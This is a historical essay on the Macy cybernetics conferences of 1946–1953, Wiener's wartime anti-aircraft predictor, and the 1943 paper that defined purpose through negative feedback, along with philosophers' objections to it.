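# The Macy cybernetics conferences and early theories of what makes a system an agent

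## The Macy conferences and the idea of feedback

The Macy conferences on cybernetics were ten small meetings in the United States between March 1946 and April 1953. Mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychiatrists and social scientists discussed how a mechanism, whether a machine or a living body, can have a goal. Their main answer was feedback, the return of information about a system's output to its input, where it affects what the system does next. For example, a thermostat senses the temperature the heater has produced and switches the heater on or off accordingly.

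The participants talked about purpose, goal-directed activity and teleology (explanation by ends or purposes), but seldom about "agents". An agent, broadly, is a system to which people attribute goal-directed action, and the word became standard in artificial intelligence only decades after the last Macy conference. It is still reasonable to call the participants early theorists of agency, because they wanted to know what has to happen inside a system before it can literally be said to have goals.

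### The foundation and the group

The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, sponsored the meetings. Frank Fremont-Smith, the head of its medical office, organized them with the support of his mentor Lawrence K. Frank, a social scientist and former executive of the foundation. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, in *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, both men already knew the physiologist Walter Cannon's work on homeostasis, the process by which the body keeps vital quantities such as temperature within limits. Fremont-Smith had helped start an informal discussion group on such subjects around 1930.

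The series grew out of a smaller meeting called "Cerebral Inhibition", to which Fremont-Smith invited a group of researchers in May 1942. The agenda covered hypnotism and the conditioned reflex. People remembered a talk on another subject by the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who presented ideas he had been developing with the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Some machines and organisms behave as if they were aiming at something. Rosenblueth explained this by circular causality, in which what a system does now depends on the results of what it did a moment ago. This explanation did not require future events to cause present ones. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later said that she was too absorbed in the lecture to notice that she had broken a tooth. In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published the argument in a paper that tied purposeful behaviour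 to negative feedback.

The audience also included the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie and Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist who studied the nervous system. McCulloch immediately began pressing for a follow-up, and Bateson did the same after the war. Fremont-Smith made McCulloch chairman, a post he kept for all ten meetings. The original plan included only biologists, neurophysiologists and mathematicians. Social scientists joined on Bateson's recommendation.

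*The Macy Conferences*, by the American Society for Cybernetics, lists a core group of twenty-one for the first conference. Besides the people already named, it included the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Walter Pitts, the neurophysiologists Ralph Gerard and Rafael Lorente de Nó, the social psychologist Kurt Lewin, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson and the statistician Leonard Savage. More than forty guests attended over the years, most of them only once. Each meeting normally lasted two days. People gave papers but spent most of the time in conversation, with Fremont-Smith occasionally acting as referee.

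The opening programme in 1946 covered both halves of the group's later debates. Von Neumann described digital computers and Lorente de Nó described the nervous system. Then Wiener surveyed self-regulating machines and Rosenblueth returned to purposive behaviour.

| Meeting | Date | Title | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–9 March 1946 | Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems | None |
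| 2 | 17–18 October 1946 | Teleological Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems | None |
| 3 | 13–14 March 1947 | As for the second | None |
| 4 | 23–24 October 1947 | Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems | None |
| 5 | 18–19 March 1948 | As for the fourth | None |
| 6 | 24–25 March 1949 | As for the fourth; the group adopts the name "cybernetics" | Edited discussion |
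| 7 | 23–24 March 1950 | "Cybernetics", with the earlier title as subtitle | Edited discussion |
| 8 | 15–16 March 1951 | As for the seventh | Edited discussion |
| 9 | 20–21 March 1952 | As for the seventh | Edited discussion |
| 10 | 22–24 April 1953 | As for the seventh | Papers only |

Sources differ on the date of the first meeting. The online encyclopedia entry *Macy conferences* gives 21–22 March 1946. The table uses the date from the American Society for Cybernetics, which is much better supported because the society's chronology draws on the two main histories of the group, by Steve Heims and Jean-Pierre Dupuy.

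The changes of title show what the group thought it was discussing. The official topic of the second and third meetings was "teleological mechanisms", and two related meetings in the autumn of 1946 also took up the subject. Bateson ran a side meeting in September on teleological mechanisms in society, and Frank arranged a larger conference under the New York Academy of Sciences, directly after the Macy meeting in October. The phrase was later dropped from the title. "Cybernetics", the title of Wiener's 1948 book, was adopted somewhat by accident. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian physicist who was new to the group and still learning English, found the full conference title daunting and proposed the single word. According to von Foerster, everyone agreed enthusiastically, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

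Von Neumann missed the sixth meeting, and neither he nor Wiener attended the eighth or any later one, although the foundation supposedly held the tenth in Princeton for von Neumann's convenience. The group's two most famous members were therefore absent when Claude Shannon, Ross Ashby and Grey Walter, who all built goal-seeking machines, came to speak in the last three years.

### How negative feedback works

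Engineers had used feedback long before anyone at these meetings based a theory of purpose on it. In the 1780s James Watt fitted the steam engine with a governor, in which two weights spin with the engine's shaft. If the engine runs too fast, the weights swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If it runs too slowly, the weights drop and the valve opens. This is negative feedback, which reduces the deviation from some state, here a certain speed.

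In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, their summary of the New York Academy conference, McCulloch and Pitts called Watt's governor the first teleological machine. They also noted how often people had rediscovered feedback. In 1826 the anatomist Charles Bell described a closed path in the body, a "nervous circle". By 1850 French physiologists were describing the reflex in much the same terms as a governor. In their account, a change in some part of the body sends a signal to the central nervous system, which sends one back to the same part and diminishes, stops or reverses the change. James Clerk Maxwell published the mathematics of the governor in 1868. The telephone engineer Harold Black arrived at feedback in 1927, while working on repeaters, the amplifiers that boost a fading signal along a line, and published the work in 1934.

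Cannon's homeostasis is the same arrangement on the scale of a whole body. When a person overheats, sweating and widened blood vessels in the skin lower the temperature, and shivering raises it when the person is too cold. Cannon had also noticed that the value the body maintains can shift with the demands on the body, as in a fever.

A servomechanism is a feedback device whose target state can be set by a signal from outside it. In a ship's steering engine, the helmsman turns a wheel and the engine moves the rudder until its angle matches. If a wave knocks the rudder aside, the engine pushes it back. If the helmsman turns the wheel again, the engine drives the rudder to the new angle. Feedback explains why the engine persists in both cases, but the helmsman chooses the angle. Besides the homeostatic and servo kinds, McCulloch and Pitts described a third, which they called appetitive, in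 which the feedback loop passes through the outside world. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship's engines is in such a loop, since each turn it makes changes the sound it receives next. They admitted that the distinctions were "a bit arbitrary", and a homeostat does become a servomechanism if someone adds a dial to set its target state.

Feedback loops carry information. A thermostat's signal has only a tiny fraction of the energy that the furnace releases, but it matters because it depends on the temperature, not because of its power. In *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, written for the tenth meeting, McCulloch said that the crucial thing was "the information about the outcome of the action to date".

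Feedback can also go wrong, and the reason is delay. A signal needs time to go round the loop, so the correction answers a deviation that is already out of date. Whether this does harm depends on the gain, which is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop, divided by its size before. (McCulloch and Pitts worded the ratio upside down, initial over returning. Their conclusions only come out right with the returning disturbance on top.)

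Take a disturbance of 10 units, and suppose that each trip reverses its sign and multiplies it by the gain.

- With a gain of 0.5 it runs 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 and so on. After ten trips about 0.01 is left.
- With a gain of 1 it runs 10, −10, 10, −10. The system oscillates for ever.
- With a gain of 1.2 it runs 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3. After ten trips the disturbance has grown to about 62.

In general, if the gain is *g*, the disturbance after *n* trips is 10 × (−*g*)ⁿ, which dies away only when *g* is below 1. In the third case, each correction is in the right direction when the error is sensed, but it is too large and arrives too late. McCulloch and Pitts called this the intrinsic disease of negative feedbacks, in which "they cease to be negative". The oscillation grows until the system breaks, or until the gain falls back to 1 at some larger size and the oscillation continues at that size.

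This picture is simplified, because gain and the effect of the delay both vary with the frequency of the disturbance. A slow disturbance barely changes during one trip around the circuit, so the returning signal still opposes it. A fast one may have reversed by the time the signal returns, and then the signal pushes it further. McCulloch himself said that a circuit may be negative for some frequencies and regenerative, meaning self-amplifying, for others. His rule that every circuit becomes regenerative once gain exceeds 1 is therefore too strict. An amplifier like Black's can run with a gain well above 1 at frequencies where the returning signal still opposes the change. The limit of 1 applies at frequencies where the delay makes the signal reinforce the change.

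The same analysis worked on the body, which is a large part of why the physiologists were excited. A tap on a tendon stretches the muscle, and a reflex loop contracts it again. If inhibitory signals fail, or the gain in the loop rises, the limb contracts rhythmically, which doctors call clonus. Clonus has the same cause as the oscillation of an unstable amplifier. Rosenblueth, Pitts and Wiener analysed it quantitatively and described the work at one of the conferences.

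In McCulloch's summary, negative feedback "determines some state to be sought by the system", because it returns the system to that state by an amount that increases with the deviation. That state is the system's goal. McCulloch and Pitts distinguished having a goal at all, which they attributed to activity in closed circuits, from having a particular goal, which depended on what the machine could discriminate and compute. A thermostat cannot seek a humidity of 40 per cent, however good its feedback loop, because it cannot sense humidity. On this account, a future state does not cause the behaviour that leads to it. An egg develops towards a particular kind of bird because of processes inside it now.

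The feedback account of goals is very broad, since any quantity that a receptor is sensitive to can serve as one, and the Macy group applied it widely. They discussed feedback in market prices, in anthills, in the rituals of isolated communities, in the banter that leads boys and roosters to fight, and in arms races. The last two are loops whose gain has risen above 1. Wiener had a statistical method for detecting such loops, which correlated two series of measurements at different time lags, but he doubted that it would work on societies, where the runs of data are too short. McCulloch recalled that the members eventually grew so weary of "far-flung uses of the notion of feedback" that they agreed to try to drop the subject for the rest of that conference.

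### What survives of the discussions

The Macy meetings with "teleological" in their title are among those with no published record. Attempts to record and transcribe the early conferences mostly failed, and Mead's notes are in a private shorthand that nobody can read. Apart from a summary that McCulloch circulated after the third meeting, the first five are documented mainly in personal papers and in recollections, some from decades later. McCulloch said that the early sessions were spent largely on clarifying the notions of feedback, so the record is thinnest for the discussions of the theory of goals.

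The foundation published Transactions from the sixth meeting on, so Pias's complete reprint, *Cybernetics*, begins in 1949. Von Foerster edited the Transactions with Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. The volumes for the sixth to ninth meetings include an edited version of the discussion, with interruptions. The volume for the tenth, held in Princeton, contains only papers. Teuber thought the discussion there was so empty that he threatened to resign if anyone published it, and they compromised by leaving it out.

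The transcripts also exaggerate how much the participants disagreed, because of how McCulloch ran the meetings. He admitted that as chairman he had deliberately given the floor to whoever disagreed, because this kept people alert. He said the Transactions carry "nary a trace" of those who understood and agreed. His own summary exaggerates agreement instead, because he was guessing who agreed from the faces round the table.

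Dupuy tried to measure what the group talked about across the whole series, counting roughly one presentation and the debate that followed as a unit of discussion. The American Society for Cybernetics reproduces his figures, which add up to 54 units. The largest share, 17, went to the idea that brain and computer are both logic machines, McCulloch's own interest. Human and social communication took up 11. Analogies between organisms and machines, the theme closest to Wiener, took up 7, as did the topic of neurosis and mental illness. Cybernetic machines, the robots that the public later identified with the whole field, took up 5 at most. Information theory had 4 units, "abnormal communication" 2 and general epistemology 1.

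Dupuy devised the categories, and someone else might well move a few units between them, but the low figure for machines looks right. In Pias's edition, the five recorded meetings fill about 700 pages. Shannon's maze-solving machine takes up six of them, Ashby's paper on homeostasis about twenty-seven, and Ashby's chess player three. A history told through the machines, the natural approach for anyone interested in artificial agents, therefore covers only a small part of what went on at the conferences.

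### A founding event, or an amplifier

Historians disagree about how much the conferences mattered. One view is that they founded a science. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) begins the field's American history with them and traces four research traditions, from computer science to family therapy, back to the original cyberneticians. The publisher's promotional page for Pias's edition goes further, calling the conferences "perhaps the most important event in the history of science" after the Second World War.

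Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, makes the opposing case from inside the American Society for Cybernetics. He argues that the meetings amplified cybernetics but did not create it. He had set out to write a summary for the society's website and concluded that much of what he had believed about the meetings was mythology. Circular causality, feedback and a mechanical account of purpose were all under discussion in May 1942, and apart from the name and some information theory, he could find no significant addition in the ten conferences that followed. Nor did the members merge into a new discipline; they remained mathematicians and psychologists. Wiener and von Neumann had promised at the first meeting that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but no economist or political scientist ever attended.

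Some participants were harsher. The biophysicist Max Delbrück, whom von Neumann had wanted as a member, came to the fifth meeting and never returned. In the 1960s he recalled it as "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Gerard, a member from the start, complained at the seventh that the group had become overconfident and was receiving unearned publicity. Even Umpleby, who dates the field's beginning to these meetings, asks why the movement broke up after them and answers, "Perhaps it never came together."

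Whitaker has the stronger case on the theory of goals, because the account of purpose that the participants came to discuss had been in print since January 1943, three years before the first meeting. The insight that feedback is a matter of information rather than energy is the most obvious candidate for a contribution by the conferences, but it may be older too. McCulloch presented it in 1953 as a discovery of the early meetings. In an earlier summary for the New York Academy, however, he and Pitts had written that the insight came first and led to Rosenblueth's collaboration with Wiener. The meetings did provide a demanding audience from a dozen fields and, towards the end, some actual machines for it to examine.

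## The 1943 paper that defined purpose as error correction

The account of purpose that the Macy group argued over came out of a failed weapons project. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research. By December he had a contract from the fire-control section of Bush's National Defense Research Committee to study how to predict an aircraft's path, and Julian Bigelow soon joined him as engineer. The project ended in January 1943, the same month that Wiener, Bigelow and Arturo Rosenblueth published a seven-page paper on purpose in a philosophy journal.

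### The anti-aircraft predictor

A heavy shell needed about twenty seconds to reach a high-flying plane, so the gun had to be aimed at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The simplest method was to measure the plane's position and velocity and assume it would continue in a straight line. But planes wander even when the pilot is trying to hold a course, and the crew tracking the plane add errors. *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener's (1942) final report to the committee, describes his attempt to find a better prediction method.

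Wiener had some reason to think a plane's past path was a guide to its future one, because a pilot under fire cannot fly however he likes. In his book *Cybernetics*, he later explained that too sharp a turn would knock the pilot unconscious or break up the plane. Moving the controls only changes the plane's acceleration, which takes time to change its velocity and more time to change its position. Wiener also expected a pilot under fire to fall back on his training.

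Wiener's first circuits were as close to pure anticipation as he could make them. They predicted well on straight stretches but overshot enormously whenever the plane turned. When he made them steadier, they predicted worse. Mindell (1996) writes in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering up to 1945, that Wiener decided this conflict was fundamental and compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

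He therefore looked for the compromise between accuracy and stability that would give the smallest error on average, and he took as his measure the mean square distance between the predicted and the actual position. His main tool was autocorrelation, the average product of each value in a series with the value a fixed number of steps later. Where it is large, the present value is a good guide to the later one. From the autocorrelations of a recorded flight Wiener calculated weights (*Y*) for eleven readings of the plane's position (*x*), one second apart, and added up the weighted readings to predict the position twenty seconds ahead:

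predicted *x*(*n* + 20) = *Y*₀*x*(*n*) + *Y*₁*x*(*n* − 1) + … + *Y*₁₀*x*(*n* − 10)

Hendrik Bode, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was working on a much simpler competing rule, the memory-point method. It draws a line from the plane's position at an earlier moment through its current position, and extends the line. With a memory of ten seconds and a lead of twenty, the prediction is 3*x*(*n*) − 2*x*(*n* − 10). A plane that has gone from 1,000 to 2,000 yards in the last ten seconds should be at 4,000 yards after another twenty. This is a special case of Wiener's formula, with a weight of 3 on the newest reading, −2 on the oldest and zero on the nine between. Wiener's method was therefore almost certain to have at least as low a mean square error on the flight that had supplied its weights, so a real test required a different flight.

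Before that, Bigelow built a device to simulate a plane's path. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. Bigelow deliberately made this too hard to do well by giving the control a misleading feel and having it set the spot's speed instead of its position. The operator's errors traced a curve rather like the track of an aircraft, and a circuit tuned on earlier runs predicted the curve to a significant degree. When Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated the predictor in July 1942, the mathematician George Stibitz operated it and felt that it was reading his mind. Warren Weaver, who headed the fire-control section, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

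The army's Anti-Aircraft Artillery Board at Camp Davis, North Carolina, then gave Wiener records of two flights, 303 and 304. He counted a prediction as a hit if it came within 40 yards of the plane. In December 1942 he used weights from flight 303 to make predictions for both flights. In January 1943 he tried a hybrid that used statistics from both flights to correct the sideways errors of Bode's method. He noted that the crudest version of this correction, cancelling the error observable at present, would be negative feedback.

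| Test | Flight | Statistical method | Ten-second memory point | Memory point fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | 303 | 43 hits | 41 hits | Not reported |
| December 1942 | 304 | 48 hits | 53 hits | Not reported |
| January 1943 | 303 | 23 hits | 22 hits | 6 hits |
| January 1943 | 304 | 49 hits | 55 hits | 35 hits |

The two tests differed in set-up, so the counts are comparable only within a row. The ten-second rule won both tests when the flights were combined, by 94 hits to 91 in December and by 77 to 72 in January. Wiener's method came closer to the plane in 90 of 134 predictions on flight 303, but most of those improvements would not have changed whether the shell did any damage, because a miss of 100 yards is about as useless as a miss of a mile. Wiener knew that mean square error did not account for this, but had used it because he could do the mathematics.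 He also found it easy to improve the score on either flight alone but not on both at once, which usually means that a formula has been fitted to chance features of its data.

Wiener concluded that his method gave no practical improvement, probably because a plane has too much chance to change its pattern in twenty seconds, and existing equipment was already closer to the best possible than he had expected. He still recommended a long-term study of tens or hundreds of flights. By Mindell's account, Bigelow had lost faith in the device earlier and doubted that Wiener could bring himself to admit it. The theory was more successful than the device. In 1944 Weaver predicted that work on smoothing, the removal of noise from tracking data, would rank among the outstanding contributions of the whole fire-control group.

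### From the gun to the gunner

An observation about the people involved in fire control carried over into the theory of purpose. In most fire-control systems of the time, one person pointed the instrument at a plane flown by another, so the mathematics of the machine had to include the person doing the pointing. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that feedback must be extremely important in voluntary action. *Cybernetics* gives the example of a man picking up a pencil. He wills the result without knowing which muscles he is using, and his nervous system continually receives information, from his eyes or from the feel of his limbs, about how far he still has to go. Syphilis of the nervous system can destroy that feeling in the limbs, and a patient who has lost it cannot pick up the pencil without a substitute, such as watching his hand.

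The best-known interpretation of this episode is by the historian of science Peter Galison, who published it in 1994 and restated it in an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). In his view, the theory was shaped by the kind of enemy Wiener designed the predictor to target. A gunner cannot talk to the pilot or see what he is doing, and can only observe the plane's motion. Wiener therefore treated pilot and plane together as a black box, a device described by its inputs and outputs without knowledge of how it works. He then modelled the gunner in the same way, including the gunner's own lags and reactions. Galison argues that Wiener went on to apply this model to human beings in general, and began to think that intention might be nothing more than self-correction. Galison does not believe that the wartime origin determined everything that followed, and points out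 that Gregory Bateson was not trying to kill people with torpedoes. But he thinks the experience of fighting a hidden, calculating opponent had a very deep influence.

Mindell disagrees, and counts Galison among the historians who give Wiener too central a role. Engineers were already treating the human operator as part of the control system. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, later the head of the committee's fire-control division, wrote to Weaver that they needed to know the characteristics of "the human being as a servo", and the committee later paid psychologists at several universities to study gunners. A year after Hazen's letter, E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories analysed a man tracking a target as a negative feedback loop running through eye, brain, muscles and handwheel, and worked out when it would oscillate. Wiener visited some of the laboratories doing this research. Mindell argues that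 Wiener brilliantly expressed what much of the engineering world was coming to think, then presented its origins as purely scientific by leaving almost all the engineers out of his books. Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* also describes the field as a wartime by-product that tried to unify different engineering cultures.

The technical record supports Mindell. Hazen was writing about the gunner as a servomechanism a year before Wiener is known to have taken up the human operator as a feedback element. The pilot in Wiener's reports was also not much of an adversary. The data came from American test flights, and Wiener thought that a pilot taking deliberate evasive action would turn too sharply for prediction to be worthwhile. His method was meant for planes trying to fly straight. In the flight tests, he calculated the weights separately from complete recorded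 flights, whereas Najafi and Galison describe a machine that started each run with no data and learned the particular pilot's habits. Even in the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*, Wiener presented a predictor that gathers its own statistics only as something one could build. Galison's reading fits the 1943 paper better than it fits the predictor, because in the paper the three authors do look at people as a gunner looks at a plane.

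### Describing behaviour from outside

The work on prediction was secret, and *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) did not mention it. The paper begins with a method it calls behaviouristic, which considers any object separately from its surroundings. The object's output is any change it produces in the surroundings, and its input is any outside event that changes it. The behaviouristic method examines the output and its relation to the input. It omits the object's internal structure, which the paper leaves to a different kind of study, called functional.

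The paper defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings that an outside observer can detect, so even a thrown stone behaves. The authors knew that a term this broad was useless by itself, and they offered their classification to narrow it.

Because the method ignores what things are made of, it can put a cat and a torpedo in the same class. But the authors found deep differences in how organisms and machines are built. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, machines largely of metal. A television receiver scans its picture point by point at about 20 million steps a second, while the human eye has some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side. The authors also expected that any robot of their day would have only rudimentary learning and memory. They denied that anyone had yet found a qualitative difference that would require separate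 methods for studying organisms and machines. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, his introduction to a reprint of the paper, Pickering writes that it erased the difference between machines, animals and humans, which he traces to Rosenblueth's thinking. This is true of the classification but too strong for the whole paper.

### The classification

The scheme divides all behaviour in two, then divides one of the halves again, and so on. The first division, between active and passive behaviour, depends on where the energy comes from. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy of its output. It may have stored that energy from an earlier input, but the input does not drive the output directly. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it controls energy that remains outside it in the air.

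"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes active behaviour as purposeful if someone can interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise as purposeless, or random. A goal, in the paper's terms, is a final condition, one that puts the object into a "definite correlation" with some other thing or event. The correlation can be spatial, as when a torpedo strikes a ship, or temporal.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejected the common view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock serves its designer's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. People can use a gun for a definite purpose, but they can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to what the gun does. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in its own right. A machine counts as purposeful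 if its own behaviour is directed towards an end state, whether or not the machine is useful to someone.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls purposeful behaviour teleological if it involves feedback, by which it means only negative feedback. With such feedback, the object's distance from its goal controls what it does along the way. A snake striking or a frog snapping at a fly has no feedback, because the movement is probably too fast for a nerve impulse to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change it. A machine set to run into a lamp also has no feedback if it cannot sense light. A machine that steers by the lamp the whole way has feedback, which helps if the lamp moves.

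Behaviour with feedback may also be predictive. An amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards a point ahead of the mouse. To do this, an animal must register both time and place. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argued that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because the smell lets it judge only distance. Prediction also requires a nervous system, or a machine's equivalent, that can use what the senses supply.

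"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ranks predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. A person throwing a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction because they have to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow or a sling requires a still higher order, though the paper does not explain how to count the orders. It says that rats and dogs probably cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions and suggests that this might be part of the gap between humans and other mammals, but it offers no experiment in support. On this scale, an anti-aircraft crew would be making at least a second-order prediction, since it has to foresee the paths of both the plane and the shell.

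Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow acknowledged that their classification of behaviour was arbitrary. Each division picks out one feature that interested them and leaves everything else in an "amorphous remainder". They could equally have divided behaviour into linear and non-linear, or continuous and discontinuous. They preferred their own scheme partly because it singled out prediction, which might lead to harder tests of what organisms can do, and it also gave purpose a place in science again.

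### Goals without a cause in the future

Scientists distrusted teleology mainly because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought it was a mistake to reject purpose along with the backward cause. They defined teleological behaviour without reference to future causes, as behaviour controlled by the difference between an object's state at a given time and the final state interpreted as its purpose. They called this difference the error. A torpedo that narrowly misses uses the same steering mechanism as one that hits, so the steering cannot be caused by a later hit.

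Teleology defined this way is compatible with determinism. Its opposite is behaviour that has a goal but no feedback on the way to it, such as a snake's strike, and both kinds are deterministic wherever determinism applies. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also declares purposefulness independent of causality, on the grounds that causality is a one-way relation whereas teleology is concerned only with behaviour. This is harder to accept, because saying that the error controls the behaviour surely means that the behaviour would have been different if the error had been different, which is a causal claim. But the paper did not need this stronger thesis, since getting rid of backward causes was enough to answer the old objection.

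### Two problems in the text

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which seems to leave purpose to the interpreter. Yet Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also described some machines as "intrinsically purposeful", and insisted that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. In their example, a person decides to lift a glass of water and the right muscles contract automatically. An experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the brain moves the muscles without triggering a purpose, and they thought this was why physiology had failed to explain voluntary movement. They may have been right, but this is a claim about what happens inside an organism, which their method excluded. They partly admitted the difficulty, calling their definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless",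 but kept the concept because it was useful. The philosopher Richard Taylor later attacked them on this point.

An outside observer can test for feedback by moving the target and watching what happens. A torpedo changes course, while a bullet and a striking snake do not, however anyone interprets their behaviour. If a purpose is intrinsic only when the system responds to a moved target, the snake has no intrinsic purpose, and neither does anything else in the class of purposeful behaviour without feedback.

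The authors wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but two sentences later they defined a class of purposeful behaviour that has none. Their remark that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time" doesn't resolve the contradiction. The snake receives such a signal when it sees the frog before striking, but this isn't negative feedback as they defined it, because the error has no influence once the strike has begun.

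If seeing the target beforehand is enough for purpose, it is hard to exclude the gun, because a gunner also sees his target first and cannot guide the bullet afterwards. The snake does its own aiming and the gun does not, but a gun and its gunner taken together are just like the snake, so the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the object. The machine that someone has set to run into a lamp is a worse case. Like the gun, it cannot sense its target and was aimed by somebody else, but "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts the machine as purposeful and the gun as not.

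The narrower term withstands these objections because whether negative feedback controls a piece of behaviour is a fairly precise question, which people can investigate by disturbing the object or moving its goal. McCulloch's later formula, in which negative feedback determines the state that a system seeks, relies only on this narrower idea and does not cover the snake's strike. Applying the wider term, "purposeful", remains a matter of interpretation in the paper.

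### The tremor and the moth

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" contains one piece of medical evidence. It describes an imaginary machine that steers towards a moving light but over-corrects, swinging more and more widely until it misses the light. It compares this machine with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. At rest, such a patient shows no obvious disturbance. When he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further and further from side to side as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

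Wiener describes in *Cybernetics* how they arrived at this. He and Bigelow had reasoned that if voluntary movement depends on feedback, too much feedback should be as damaging as too little. They asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for something and then oscillate uncontrollably. He immediately replied that this happens in purpose tremor, a condition often associated with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener called this "a most significant confirmation" of their hypothesis.

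The symptom deserves some weight as evidence, because the two men had worked out from theory what it should look like before they knew it existed. It also appears at the predicted time, when the patient is trying to do something. But nobody had measured anything. A growing oscillation suggests an unstable loop somewhere, but it doesn't show that regulating that loop is the cerebellum's job, let alone its main one. Wiener and Rosenblueth regarded the paper as a programme for experiments they had yet to do.

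Some years later Wiener had a machine much like the imaginary one, which the engineer Henry Singleton built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiener described it in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book first published in 1950. It was a small three-wheeled cart with two photocells facing forward, one towards the left and one towards the right. The difference between their signals controlled the steering, so the cart turned towards the brighter side, and turning changed the light that fell on the cells. With the connection reversed, the cart moved away from the light. Wiener called it the moth in the first arrangement and the bedbug in the second.

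The cart had two feedback loops. One passed through the outside world, from the light to the photocells to the steering and back. When Wiener turned the amplification in this loop too high, the cart still headed for the light but swung from side to side in growing arcs, like the cerebellar patient's hand. The other loop was inside the cart and held the steering at the angle set by the photocells. Too much amplification there made the steering shake even in the dark. Wiener likened this to the tremor of Parkinson's disease, which typically appears at rest.

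The cart could reproduce two tremors that doctors distinguish in patients, each through a separate feedback loop. This was good evidence that excessive feedback is enough to cause such tremors, but not that it causes them in the brain. Under the 1943 classification, the moth was active, purposeful and guided by feedback, but it could not predict, so it belonged to the same class as the amoeba.

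## Objections from Richard Taylor and Hans Jonas, and the replies

Wiener's moth counted as purposeful under the 1943 definition because an onlooker could interpret its movements as directed at the lamp. Two philosophers thought this standard was far too loose. Richard Taylor, of Brown University, argued in 1950 that the definition covered things nobody would call purposeful. Hans Jonas, a German who had settled in North America, argued in 1953 that no amount of feedback could give a machine a purpose of its own.

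### The exchange of 1950

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, the journal that had published the original paper, printed Taylor's criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. Bigelow did not sign the reply. Taylor (1950) explained in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that he was returning to a seven-year-old essay because cybernetics had since become famous.

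Taylor went through the definitions one at a time. If any change relative to the surroundings is behaviour, a still object is behaving when the things around it move. The definition of a goal depends on a "definite correlation" with another object or event, but the 1943 paper uses the word "correlation" only once and does not define it. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and nearly everything stands in some relation to something.

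Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on theories of purpose since the behaviourists, recounts the counterexamples that followed. In the 1943 scheme, a clock had no purpose because its movement had no final condition. But a clock that breaks down at midnight on 1 January reaches a final condition correlated in time with the new year, so under the scheme it acquires a purpose by breaking. The scheme also classed a roulette wheel as purposeless, but a wheel with a weight added to one side tends to stop in the same place, which would make it purposeful too.

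Taylor also doubted that a goal is generally an object in the surroundings. A torpedo's goal is the destruction of the ship, not the ship itself, and King Arthur's knights looked for a Holy Grail that did not exist.

Rosenblueth and Wiener were plainly annoyed, and remarked that there seemed to be little in their paper to which Taylor did not object. But they gave way on the weighted roulette wheel, unexpectedly widening their definition of purposeful behaviour to include it rather than tightening the definition to exclude it. Under the 1943 definition, only active behaviour, in which the object supplies its own energy, could be purposeful. Nahas points out that in their reply they also allowed for passive purposeful behaviour, and gave the compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel as examples.

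They conceded nothing on method, writing that if science was to use the idea of purpose, purpose had to "be recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from the structure or nature of the thing acting. Their example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes at the head of a chapter on feedback, is a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether the driver was a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls.

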